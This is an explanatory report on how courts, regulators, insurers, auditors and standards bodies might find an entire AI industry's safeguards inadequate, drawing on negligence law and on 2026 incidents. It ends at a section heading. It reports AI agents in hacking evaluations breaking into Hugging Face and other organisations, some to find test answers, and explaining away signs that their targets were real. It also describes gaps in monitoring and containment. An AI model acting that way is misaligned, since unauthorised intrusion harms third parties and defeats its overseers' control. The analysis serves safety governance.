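# Who can find an entire industry's AI safeguards inadequate: courts, regulators, insurers, auditors and standards bodies

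## What it means to find a whole industry's safeguards inadequate

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. To guard against severe harm, each tests its models for dangerous abilities, protects them from theft, screens users' requests, and sometimes limits or delays a release. In this report, a safeguard is any measure that makes severe harm from a model less likely or less serious. Developers still decide much of the detail themselves, often in similar ways. These shared practices form an industry custom, which is what firms in a trade ordinarily do, whether or not it is enough.

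People who want to know whether a developer is careful usually compare it with its rivals. They can do this without deciding how much safety is enough, and it works when at least one firm takes proper precautions, because that firm shows what the others could do. If every firm omits the same precaution, the comparison doesn't reveal the omission, and the top-ranked firm still looks responsible.

There is also little reason to expect the firms to make different mistakes. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warned in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that under competitive pressure, one developer's irresponsible practices could weaken the others' incentive to be careful. If they are right, low standards spread, and the firms look more alike as that happens.

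### Behind its peers, in breach of a rule, or doing too little

The complaint that a developer's safeguards are "inadequate" can express three different judgements. A peer comparison is a judgement that the firm does less than its rivals. A conformity finding is a judgement about whether the firm did what a given rule, standard or its own policy says. An adequacy finding is a judgement about whether what the rule, standard or custom asks for is enough. Only an adequacy finding can condemn a whole industry. A peer comparison uses the rivals' conduct as its benchmark and a conformity finding uses the text of the rule, so neither can show that the benchmark itself falls short.

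A developer can lead its field, keep every promise in its published safety policy, and still take too little care, because it wrote the policy itself and could have promised more. It can also take enough care but break a rule that demands more than anybody needs. US courts already draw a similar distinction between compliance and adequate care. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a firm typically has to comply with regulation to avoid liability, but compliance alone does not protect it unless a legislature has said so.

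Conformity and adequacy are hard to separate when a rule is loosely worded. If a law requires developers to take "reasonable" care, whoever applies it must first set the level of care that counts as reasonable, and only then can they decide whether a firm complied.

Finding an industry's safeguards inadequate requires a standard from outside the industry. One option is a limit on risk, which makes an activity unacceptable above some probability of disaster, whatever it costs to make it safer. Another is a cost comparison, which makes safeguards inadequate if firms leave out a feasible precaution that would prevent more harm, on average, than it costs. People can reasonably disagree about which to use, but the cost comparison is easier to work through in numbers.

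### An invented example

Suppose every frontier developer tests its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, on networks connected to the internet. Isolating the tests is feasible, meaning that any of the firms could do it and the tests would still serve their purpose. Isolation would cost each firm $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance that the firm's tests set off a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.02% to 0.01%. These figures are hypothetical.

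The expected loss is the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by its size:

- without isolation, 0.0002 × $1 trillion = $200 million a year for each firm;
- with isolation, 0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million a year for each firm.

Isolation therefore saves $100 million a year on average and costs $50 million, so every firm is leaving out a precaution that is justified by the cost yardstick.

Comparing the firms with one another would reveal no deficiency, since they all test in the same way. If no rule or company policy requires isolation, conformity assessments would find no violations either. No firm has much reason to isolate its tests first, because it would spend $50 million a year that its rivals keep, while most of the benefit would go to strangers who would otherwise bear the loss.

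A long record without a catastrophe would not show that an industry's safeguards are adequate. If five firms test for ten years and each has a 0.02% chance of a catastrophe per year, the chance of at least one is about 1%, or about 0.5% with isolation. So even an industry that did too little would have about a 99% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. Someone has to estimate the risk, because the industry's record will almost never reveal it in time.

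That is a problem for the critics too. If isolation brought the risk down only to 0.016%, it would save $40 million a year and no longer be worth its cost (the break-even point is 0.015%). If it brought the risk down to 0.005%, it would save $150 million. Developers could fairly object that a body condemning the custom would be basing its verdict on a difference of a few thousandths of a percentage point in the probability of something that has never happened. Someone who prefers a ceiling on risk might still think one in 10,000 is too high, and find the industry's safeguards inadequate even if it isolated every test.

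### Five bodies and four tests

Five kinds of body might find a whole industry's safeguards inadequate. Courts decide, after harm has occurred, whether a firm must pay for it. In a negligence case, they ask whether the firm took the care that a reasonable person would take. Regulators are public authorities that enforce rules and can act before any harm occurs. The European Commission, for instance, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on their recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Insurers take on a firm's losses in return for a premium, so they must price its risks, and they can refuse to insure it. Auditors examine a developer's systems and practices from outside, using non-public information, and report what they find. Standards bodies bring together committees, which usually include the affected industry, to agree on technical norms.

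How much weight a body's finding deserves depends on four things: its expertise, its timing, its independence and its enforcement power.

Expertise covers technical skill and access to the facts. In the invented example, a body would have to know how the developers run their tests, what isolation would cost them and how much it would reduce the risk. The companies hold much of that knowledge. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect regulators to have significantly less information and technical competence than the frontier developers they would oversee.

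Timing is whether a body makes its finding before the catastrophe (ex ante) or after it (ex post). In the example, an ex ante finding could halve the risk, whereas an ex post finding would come after the loss of a trillion dollars and could only help with the next catastrophe. A body that acts only after harm can still act before a large accident if a smaller one happens first and gives it something to judge.

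Independence is the degree to which developers can shape the finding, whether by paying for it, sitting on the committee, lobbying, or controlling what the body may see and publish. A recent case shows how partial independence can be. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers. The conclusions were METR's own, and readers cannot check most of what lies behind them. (The study concerned the pace of research and was not a verdict on safeguards.)

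Enforcement power is the body's ability to make a developer pay, stop an activity, change a practice or publish a document. A finding that the body can't enforce may still matter if someone else acts on it.

Doing well on one test can make a body do worse on another. METR's expertise in that study depended on access that Anthropic chose to give, with redactions.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

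On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models were responsible. They had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. The test gave them no direct internet access, but they found a way out by themselves. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

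In its fuller account on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "this incident should never have occurred". It conceded that it had not extended the safeguards on its released models to all of its internal tests. It was already monitoring its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp their significance. An AI safety nonprofit has since sued OpenAI (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit" (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking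 again*, 2026).

OpenAI's first disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that, across three cases, three different Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several developers, had built the test environments. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

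Anthropic later revised both the count and the explanation. In August it found a fourth incident, dating from January, among records that its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train the models to behave as intended. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and that they would take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. It also admitted that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed. The July report appeared within a week of the discovery, so some error is forgivable, but anyone who relied on it alone would have judged Anthropic's safeguards too favorably.

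Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey reported for Reuters that Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. OpenAI's models had also been through the faulty environment. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a further incident at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face intrusion.

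Incidents at four developers are stronger evidence that common industry practice is at fault than incidents at two, but weaker than the number suggests. In early August, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traced the problem to a single test scenario and insisted that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents, though Anthropic's July report described a different scenario behind each of its three cases. If one tester's mistake explains the incidents at most of these developers, they are not independent pieces of evidence.

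Sharing a tester does not excuse the developers, however. They had all relied on the same outside company to keep the tests contained, and for months nothing else caught the error. Google's incidents date from May, and an Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the relevant developers heard about the problem in late July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the company as "largely relying on a single layer of defense". The Hugging Face intrusion had a different cause, because the models broke out of an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal. Yet the same protections were missing behind the failed barrier. The release safeguards were deliberately off so that the test would measure the models' full ability, and no live monitor was in place to stop them. Two quite different failures exposed the same gap, which is better evidence about common practice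 than the number of companies involved.

Comparing companies with each other doesn't show whether all of their safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic ended its July report with a list of differences from OpenAI's case, including that its own models had used an open connection and had not broken out of a sealed environment. These differences are real and may well show that Anthropic's incidents were less alarming, but they have no bearing on whether both companies were protecting their tests too lightly.

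The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests frontier models, had a similar accident. On 28 July it found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. This case is the closest to the invented example because the institute connected its test to the internet on purpose, whereas Irregular's customers believed theirs had no connection.

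The real choice is also harder than the one in the hypothetical. Irregular argues that a realistic test sometimes needs internet access because real attackers use the internet, and that a test without it may underestimate what a model could do after release. If so, isolation also makes tests less informative, a drawback the $50 million doesn't include. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. None came near a catastrophe, and they can't be used to estimate the probability of a trillion-dollar loss.

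Anthropic's requests to its outside testers bear on whether stronger safeguards are feasible. By the end of August, it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate those tests from the internet by default, verify the isolation before each test, and monitor the models during it. Anthropic said it was following the same practices, and it allowed exceptions where a test needs the internet. OpenAI wrote that the risks extend beyond OpenAI and "will require the attention of the whole industry".

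## How a court can find an entire industry negligent

A US court can hold a firm negligent even if it took every precaution its rivals took. The rule goes back to a 1932 case about two tugboats, and plaintiffs' lawyers still cite it when a defendant argues that its precautions were normal for its industry.

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Industry custom bears mainly on breach. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a firm's failure to follow its industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following them is weaker evidence in the firm's favor, because the firm can tell the jury that it did so but may still lose.

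### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where ships could shelter. A gale caught them off the New Jersey coast the next day. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both sank with their coal after rescuers had taken off the crews.

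The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day, and one of them included rising easterly winds. Four other tows took shelter at the breakwater, and the masters who testified had heard that forecast or something like it. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had not, because the company that owned the tugs supplied no radios and the only sets on board, which belonged to the masters, did not work.

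The owners of the barges and the coal sued. The trial judge, Alfred Coxe, held the tugs liable in October 1931, and the tug company appealed. In July 1932, four years and four months after the storm, the federal appeals court in New York upheld the decision in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand. (Formally the court held the tugs unseaworthy, but lawyers have treated the opinion as a statement about negligence ever since.)

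Hand accepted that only one tug line fitted radios and that the industry had no general custom of doing so, but he decided that this did not settle the question. A suitable radio cost little and worked reasonably well if maintained. A tug towing half a mile of loaded barges could hardly manoeuvre once a storm arrived, so its master badly needed advance warning. Hand wrote that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". If custom were decisive, an industry could lower its own legal duty by being slow. He concluded that courts "must in the end say what is required", and that some precautions are so important that universal neglect does not excuse omitting them.

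The case did not involve neglect by an entire trade. One line had fitted radios, so Hand could say of such firms that "they were right, and the others too slack". His remarks about an entire trade went further than the case required. Coxe had even found that about 90% of coastal tugs carried a radio, though many of the sets belonged to the masters. Coxe saw a nearly universal practice, while Hand saw no custom at all because he looked at what the owners supplied.

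So *Hooper* is a much easier precedent to use once one firm has taken a precaution that others have not. Anthropic may have done that in August 2026, when it asked its outside testers to isolate their tests by default. If another developer runs a test without isolation next year and it causes harm, the plaintiff can argue that Anthropic was right and the other firm too slack. A plaintiff suing over a test run in May, before Anthropic's request, would have to rely on Hand's broader remarks.

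### The Hand formula

Hand put the idea into algebra in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge called the *Anna C* had broken loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sunk with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether her owner should have kept somebody on board. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

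B < P × L.

In a crowded wartime harbour, during working hours, Hand thought it fair to require an attendant.

In the invented example, B is the $50 million a year that isolation costs and P × L is the $100 million that it saves, so every developer is negligent. P is the 0.01 percentage points by which isolation reduces the risk, not the full 0.02%, because isolation would not prevent all of the harm. The calculation doesn't include the conduct of other firms, so a court can use it to find a whole industry negligent as easily as one firm.

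The result depends heavily on which losses a court counts in L. Suppose the first case concerns an ordinary intrusion that cost the victim $20 million to clean up, and that isolation would cut the yearly chance of such an intrusion from 50% to 10%. Counting only that harm, isolation saves $8 million a year, which doesn't justify its $50 million cost. If the court also counts the risk of catastrophe, isolation saves $108 million. The plaintiff's lawyers would want the court to count both risks, and the developer's lawyers would call the second one speculative. A case about a small accident lets a court rule early, but it also makes the court more likely to consider only small losses.

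Judges rarely have real numbers to put into the formula. Hand conceded in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the cost of care is the only one of the three quantities anyone can ever measure, and that often even this is impossible. Frontier AI developers could probably estimate the cost of care (B) quite well. The probability of harm (P) would be a matter of expert opinion, and whether the jury found negligence could depend on which expert it believed.

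### When a whole profession lost

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State went further than Hand had needed to and held two ophthalmologists negligent as a matter of law for omitting a test that their profession did not routinely give to patients under 40. Barbara Helling had been seeing them since 1959, but they did not measure her eye pressure until 1968, when she was 32 and glaucoma had already destroyed her peripheral vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the doctors had followed the usual practice, since only about one in 25,000 people under 40 had the disease. The jury found for the doctors. The supreme court quoted *Hooper* and reversed the verdict because the test was cheap, simple and harmless.

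Most American courts of the time would have treated the experts' agreement as decisive. In medical cases they traditionally let the profession set its own standard, so a doctor who followed customary practice was not negligent, because judges doubted their ability to second-guess medicine. That deference has weakened. In 2000 the legal scholar Philip Peters counted a dozen states that had expressly refused to be bound by medical custom. Software developers have a weaker claim to deference than doctors, since courts have mostly declined to treat programming as a profession with its own malpractice standard.

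*Helling* is the better precedent for an industry that all omits the same precaution, but it also shows how such a ruling can go wrong. The judges treated the glaucoma test as nearly free. At an illustrative $10 a test, finding one case among 25,000 young patients would cost $250,000, which sounds reasonable for someone's sight but excludes the further examinations that follow when pressure tests flag healthy eyes, as they often do. A court would make a similar mistake if it put the cost of isolation at $50 million and ignored the realism developers might lose.

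Washington's legislature passed a statute in 1975 meant to restore the professional standard, but the state's supreme court held four years later that the *Helling* rule had survived it. Few courts elsewhere adopted the rule. An industry that loses in court can ask the legislature to change the law. A verdict against one company does not bind its rivals, which were not parties to the case and can argue the point themselves. An appellate decision like *Helling* has wider effect because lower courts in the same state have to follow it.

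### Epstein's objection

Richard Epstein, a torts scholar then at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* (1992) that Hand had taken the law in the wrong direction. He thought judges should normally treat custom as decisive when the parties have a contract with each other. Barge owners and tug owners bargain repeatedly. If radios are worth more to the barge owner than they cost, a tug company can fit them and charge for the better service, or lose business to a company that does. Custom then reflects what many informed people found worth paying for, and a judge who sees one wreck is unlikely to assess that value better than they did.

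Epstein did not extend this trust in custom to injuries to strangers. A bystander injured by an explosion across the street had no say in the explosives trade's practices and got no discount for its risks. Firms can settle on a custom that leaves outsiders to bear the losses, so the custom is weak evidence of how much care outsiders deserve.

The facts of *Hooper* fit his view fairly well. Contracts linked the tug company, the barge owner and the owners of the coal. If Coxe was right that nearly all tugs carried radios, the court could also have held the company liable for falling below the custom, without questioning the custom itself.

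His distinction is much less helpful to frontier developers. Hugging Face had not bargained with OpenAI over how OpenAI would contain its hacking tests, and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not bargained with Anthropic either. The victims of a catastrophe would also mostly be strangers to the developer. Epstein, *Hooper*'s best-known critic, therefore gives developers little reason to expect courts to defer to industry custom on the harms that matter most here. His defence of custom has more force when a business customer buys access to a model and negotiates over its safeguards, provided the customer can tell good safeguards from bad ones.

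### What a court can know

Even if courts have the authority to reject a custom, they may judge it badly because they decide after an accident, when everybody knows that the precaution would have been useful. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how much this matters in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group of volunteers to imagine a public hearing and decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against a river flood that might damage private property. A second group got parallel evidence in an imagined trial after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent to go without the precaution. A third group judged the same trial but received a warning about hindsight.

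Of those who looked ahead, 24% thought the precaution worth taking, while 57% of those who looked back found the city negligent for not taking it. The figure was almost the same, 56%, among those who were given the warning. People in the trial groups also thought the flood had been more likely. These were simulated cases, and deciding whether to blame a city may differ from deciding how to spend its budget in ways that have little to do with hindsight. But professional training doesn't seem to remove the effect of hindsight. Rachlinski and two colleagues reported in 2001 that when 167 federal magistrate judges were asked which outcome of an appeal had been most likely, knowing the actual outcome swayed their answers.

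A hindsight error of this kind could badly distort the result of the Hand formula. Suppose a jury, after the trillion-dollar catastrophe, believes that the yearly risk was 2% when it was really 0.02%. The jury would then value isolation that halves the risk at $10 billion a year to each firm, a hundred times its true value. It would reach the right verdict on isolation, but it would also find a developer negligent for omitting a $5 billion precaution that was not worth its cost.

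Rachlinski later suggested that courts limit hindsight bias by relying on standards that existed before the accident, including custom. But the more a court defers to custom, the less able it is to find that the custom was too lax.

Documents from before the accident offer a better remedy, and courts have an advantage over outside evaluators in obtaining them. Once a case survives the early motions, the plaintiff can use discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, to demand internal records and question employees under oath. A judge can punish a company that refuses, whereas METR, an outside evaluator, saw what Anthropic agreed to show it. A plaintiff with a negligence claim over the Hugging Face intrusion could ask who at OpenAI knew of the warning signs in May, whether anybody had proposed live monitoring, and what the company thought it would cost. A jury could learn far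 more about how the risk appeared at the time from an engineer's estimate made in April than from an expert's reconstruction two years later.

The public may see little of this, because judges often let companies keep trade secrets under seal and most viable claims settle before a judge or jury rules on the industry's custom.

Courts can also rely on expert witnesses to explain AI containment. Each side hires its own, the judge excludes those whose methods are unreliable, and the jury decides which of the rest to believe. The experts provide knowledge that courts lack, but the parties select and pay them. Because the field has only a handful of leading companies, many of the best-qualified people will have worked for a defendant or one of its rivals, and some will own shares in them. US federal judges can appoint a neutral expert but seldom do.

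Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that courts are more independent than a single central agency because an industry would find it harder to influence many courts across many states. They add that rich companies can still shape the law across several courts or lobby for statutes that limit liability.

### Inferring carelessness from what a model did

Plaintiffs often struggle to prove exactly which precaution a developer should have taken. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, defends negligence as the main basis for holding developers liable, but wants courts to address this problem by borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a new car's brakes fail on an empty road, a jury may infer a defect even though the driver can't identify the faulty part. Under his proposal,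 a jury could likewise infer that a developer was careless if its model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safe performance people were entitled to expect. The plaintiff could reach the jury without further evidence of breach.

An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers is about as close to the first case as one could find. The inference also doesn't depend on industry custom, because the plaintiff doesn't have to show that any rival would have prevented the break-in. If four developers' models all commit such break-ins, all four developers could face the same inference.

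A developer might object that nobody yet knows how to make models behave reliably, so even the most careful firm will sometimes have a malfunction. Inferring carelessness from a malfunction would then work much like strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Part of the answer is that Ramakrishnan would allow the jury to draw the inference but not require it to. The developer could rebut it with records of its testing, containment and monitoring, which the plaintiff needs and the public lacks. The objection still has some force, since jurors who have just heard about a rogue agent may not give those records much weight.

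Another drawback of the doctrine for judging industry-wide safeguards is that a jury could find a developer careless without deciding what the developer should have done. The verdict would put pressure on every firm with similar models, but those firms would not learn from it whether to isolate tests, watch them live or stop running them.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating the risks of their own models and publishing what they find, even though society relies on them to discover those risks. A developer that investigates a risk creates evidence for a future plaintiff. He calls liability after the event, if used alone, "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

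In the Hugging Face litigation, OpenAI's own disclosures supplied a good part of the case against it. The nonprofit that sued in September took much of its account from OpenAI's technical report and from a METR report published the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Defenders of liability reply that negligence law judges a company by what it should have known as well as by what it knew, so a developer may be negligent precisely because it avoided dangerous-capability tests. In practice, though, it is hard to prove what a test would have revealed if nobody ran it. Other defenders, such as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, favour strict liability for some AI harms. Under strict liability, a firm must pay regardless of what it knew, so it gains less by staying ignorant. It would still have some reason to do so, because its internal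 records could help a victim prove that its model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to the liability rules can fully solve the problem.

The law of evidence also gives some protection. In federal courts and in California, a plaintiff generally can't use a defendant's later repairs to prove its earlier negligence, so OpenAI could deploy better monitoring without admitting that the old arrangement was careless. But many courts admit a company's own analysis of what went wrong, and most federal courts apply the rule only to the defendant's own repairs. So a plaintiff suing Google or Meta could usually point to Anthropic's new testing rules as evidence that isolation is feasible.

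The companies' conduct in 2026 also counts against the bleakest version of the warning. Anthropic searched its records and published incidents that the victims had not noticed. But it did so before the first of these lawsuits, and the better test will be how much developers look for and disclose after the next incident. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or credibly neutral experts have to check that developers are investigating their risks, which courts can't do before anybody has been harmed.

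### LASST v. OpenAI

The nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), is based in New York and filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (Penal Code section 502), which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. LASST also alleges that OpenAI introduced a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems and took or used its data.

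Section 502 gives the right to sue mainly to the owner of the computers, and Hugging Face has not sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and attributed its inaction to "structural reasons". LASST therefore brought its case under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge business practices that are unfair or violate another statute.

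LASST still needs standing, meaning an injury of its own that entitles it to sue. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the intrusion. That may be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can have standing if it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it does not spend that time on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI can contest whether public briefings qualify.

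AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, removes one defence that OpenAI might have tried. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Other defences remain, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. Section 502 also requires that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which AB 316 doesn't establish. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI could answer that nobody at the company knew its agents were inside Hugging Face. AB 316 may also fit this case poorly, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the computers belonged to somebody else.

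LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages. The court order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents, and from engaging in unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. Whitmer told Lotz that he hoped an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. OpenAI's spokesman called the intrusion a serious incident, said the company had taken a series of actions in response, and rejected the lawsuit as meritless. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

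LASST could win all of this without any ruling on whether the industry's safeguards are good enough. The computer-crime claim depends on access, permission and knowledge, not on the quality of a developer's containment, so a developer with dreadful containment would not be liable if its agents happened to stay inside. OpenAI's decision to run the tests without its usual cyber safeguards may help to prove knowledge, but the judge would not have to say which safeguards OpenAI had a duty to use. An order not to hack anybody would also let OpenAI choose how to comply.

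The unfairness claim is closer to a negligence claim. LASST argues that OpenAI unfairly leaves others to bear the harms of its unsafe decisions. California courts have used several tests of unfairness, and one weighs a practice's usefulness against its harm, much as Hand weighed burdens against expected losses. A judge who applied that test to uncontained agent testing would have to consider what safer testing would cost. But the judge could also decide the case on section 502 without reaching that question.

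### Newer suits and the missing ruling on custom

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly tested experimental technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta called the Hugging Face intrusion one of 80 known incidents. To accept the allegation about safeguards, a court would have to form some view of what adequate protection requires.

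OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That was a press statement and may not become its legal defence. If it means that other developers took the same precautions, *Hooper* counters the argument, at least by analogy, since the claims rest on state statutes. If it means that nobody knows how to prevent such behaviour, the argument is stronger, because Hand condemned the neglect of devices that were *available*. Perhaps no developer can yet train a model never to attempt an intrusion, but live monitoring was available, since OpenAI already used it in many training runs.

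Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. ChatAI's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Face First State Lawsuit Over AI Safety* (2026) lists negligence and product liability among the claims. In September, the attorney general asked the court for a temporary order against developing models without independent oversight.

No US court appears to have decided yet whether frontier developers' customary safeguards amount to reasonable care. Earlier AI negligence cases have mostly concerned chatbots and their users, and have not decided that question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought after a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and product-liability claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial on whether the company's safeguards met a standard of care.

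The broadest case names nearly the whole industry as defendants. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm and know of no reliable method to control their systems. It quotes the companies' own executives on the dangers, another example of candid statements being used as evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted that by 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

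The nonprofit plaintiffs say that no adequate safeguard exists, and they ask the judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Hand never had to consider such a request. He could only order payment for the lost coal and barges, but everyone knew that a careful tug owner should buy a radio. A judge could still apply the Hand formula by treating B as the burden of stopping development, which includes losing whatever good the models would have done, in medicine and elsewhere. The judge would have to weigh that burden against the probability of a disaster, on which experts disagree widely, and would have no cheap device on the market or careful competitor to use as a benchmark.

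## Why a judgment after a catastrophe may come too late

A court that rules after a catastrophe can order the developer to compensate the victims. The prospect of that order can also deter developers in advance, even if courts are slow, because a firm that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. But this deterrence depends on the firm expecting to pay about as much as the harm costs, and some disasters would cost more than any firm could pay.

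In the invented example, a test causes $1 trillion in losses. If a court can collect only $100 billion from the developer, the victims recover a tenth of their losses. Taxpayers could cover the rest through a public fund, but that would give the developer no further reason to be careful.

### Shavell's four determinants

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell asked when a society should control a danger through lawsuits and when it should set safety rules in advance. He argued that the answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

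Firms usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, which favours liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumed that a regulator can't observe each firm's circumstances and has to set one standard for all of them. Low-risk firms then spend too much on safety and high-risk firms too little. A firm that expects to pay for its accidents can instead choose its precautions using what it knows about its own risks. Gabriel Weil, the defender of strict liability, made a similar case on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He said that nobody yet knows which steps would make an advanced AI system safe, so the law should leave the companies to find out, since they have most of the expertise.

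The incidents of summer 2026 make this advantage look smaller, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both slow to recognise what their own models were doing. A firm that doesn't see a risk won't spend money on reducing it, however large its eventual liability. Shavell also allowed that if firms underestimate a danger they all share, a regulator that understands it better can correct the error by raising the standard.

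Regulation has the advantage when a firm could do more harm than it can pay for, because a rule that requires isolation applies equally to rich and poor developers.

The chance that victims won't sue also tends to favour regulation. Shavell pointed out that they may not sue if they can't trace the harm to its source or if it is spread thinly over many people. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, and Hugging Face, which knows whose models broke in, has not sued. A trillion-dollar catastrophe would produce many willing plaintiffs, but they would still have to trace it to one developer's model.

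Liability is normally cheaper to run than regulation, because courts spend nothing on a danger until it hurts somebody, while inspectors must be paid every year. This matters less when there are so few frontier developers. In the invented example, even if inspecting each firm cost $20 million a year, society would be $30 million better off if the regulator got the firm to isolate its tests.

Shavell concluded that lawsuits work well for the typical accident between private parties, but that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment also need rules that constrain them directly. He was writing about hazards in general, decades before frontier AI, but his reasoning applies well to it. Courts can handle an intrusion that costs the victim $20 million as a typical case, whereas the risk of a catastrophe calls for direct rules as well. In Shavell's model, combining liability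 with a rule usually works best, because liability pushes the riskier firms to do more than the rule requires. But if firms can pay for only a small part of the harm, liability adds nothing to the rule.

Lawyers who work on AI disagree about how much to rely on tort law rather than regulation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung regard tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on people who have no say. This argument holds only if developers expect to pay for those risks.

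### The judgment-proof calculation

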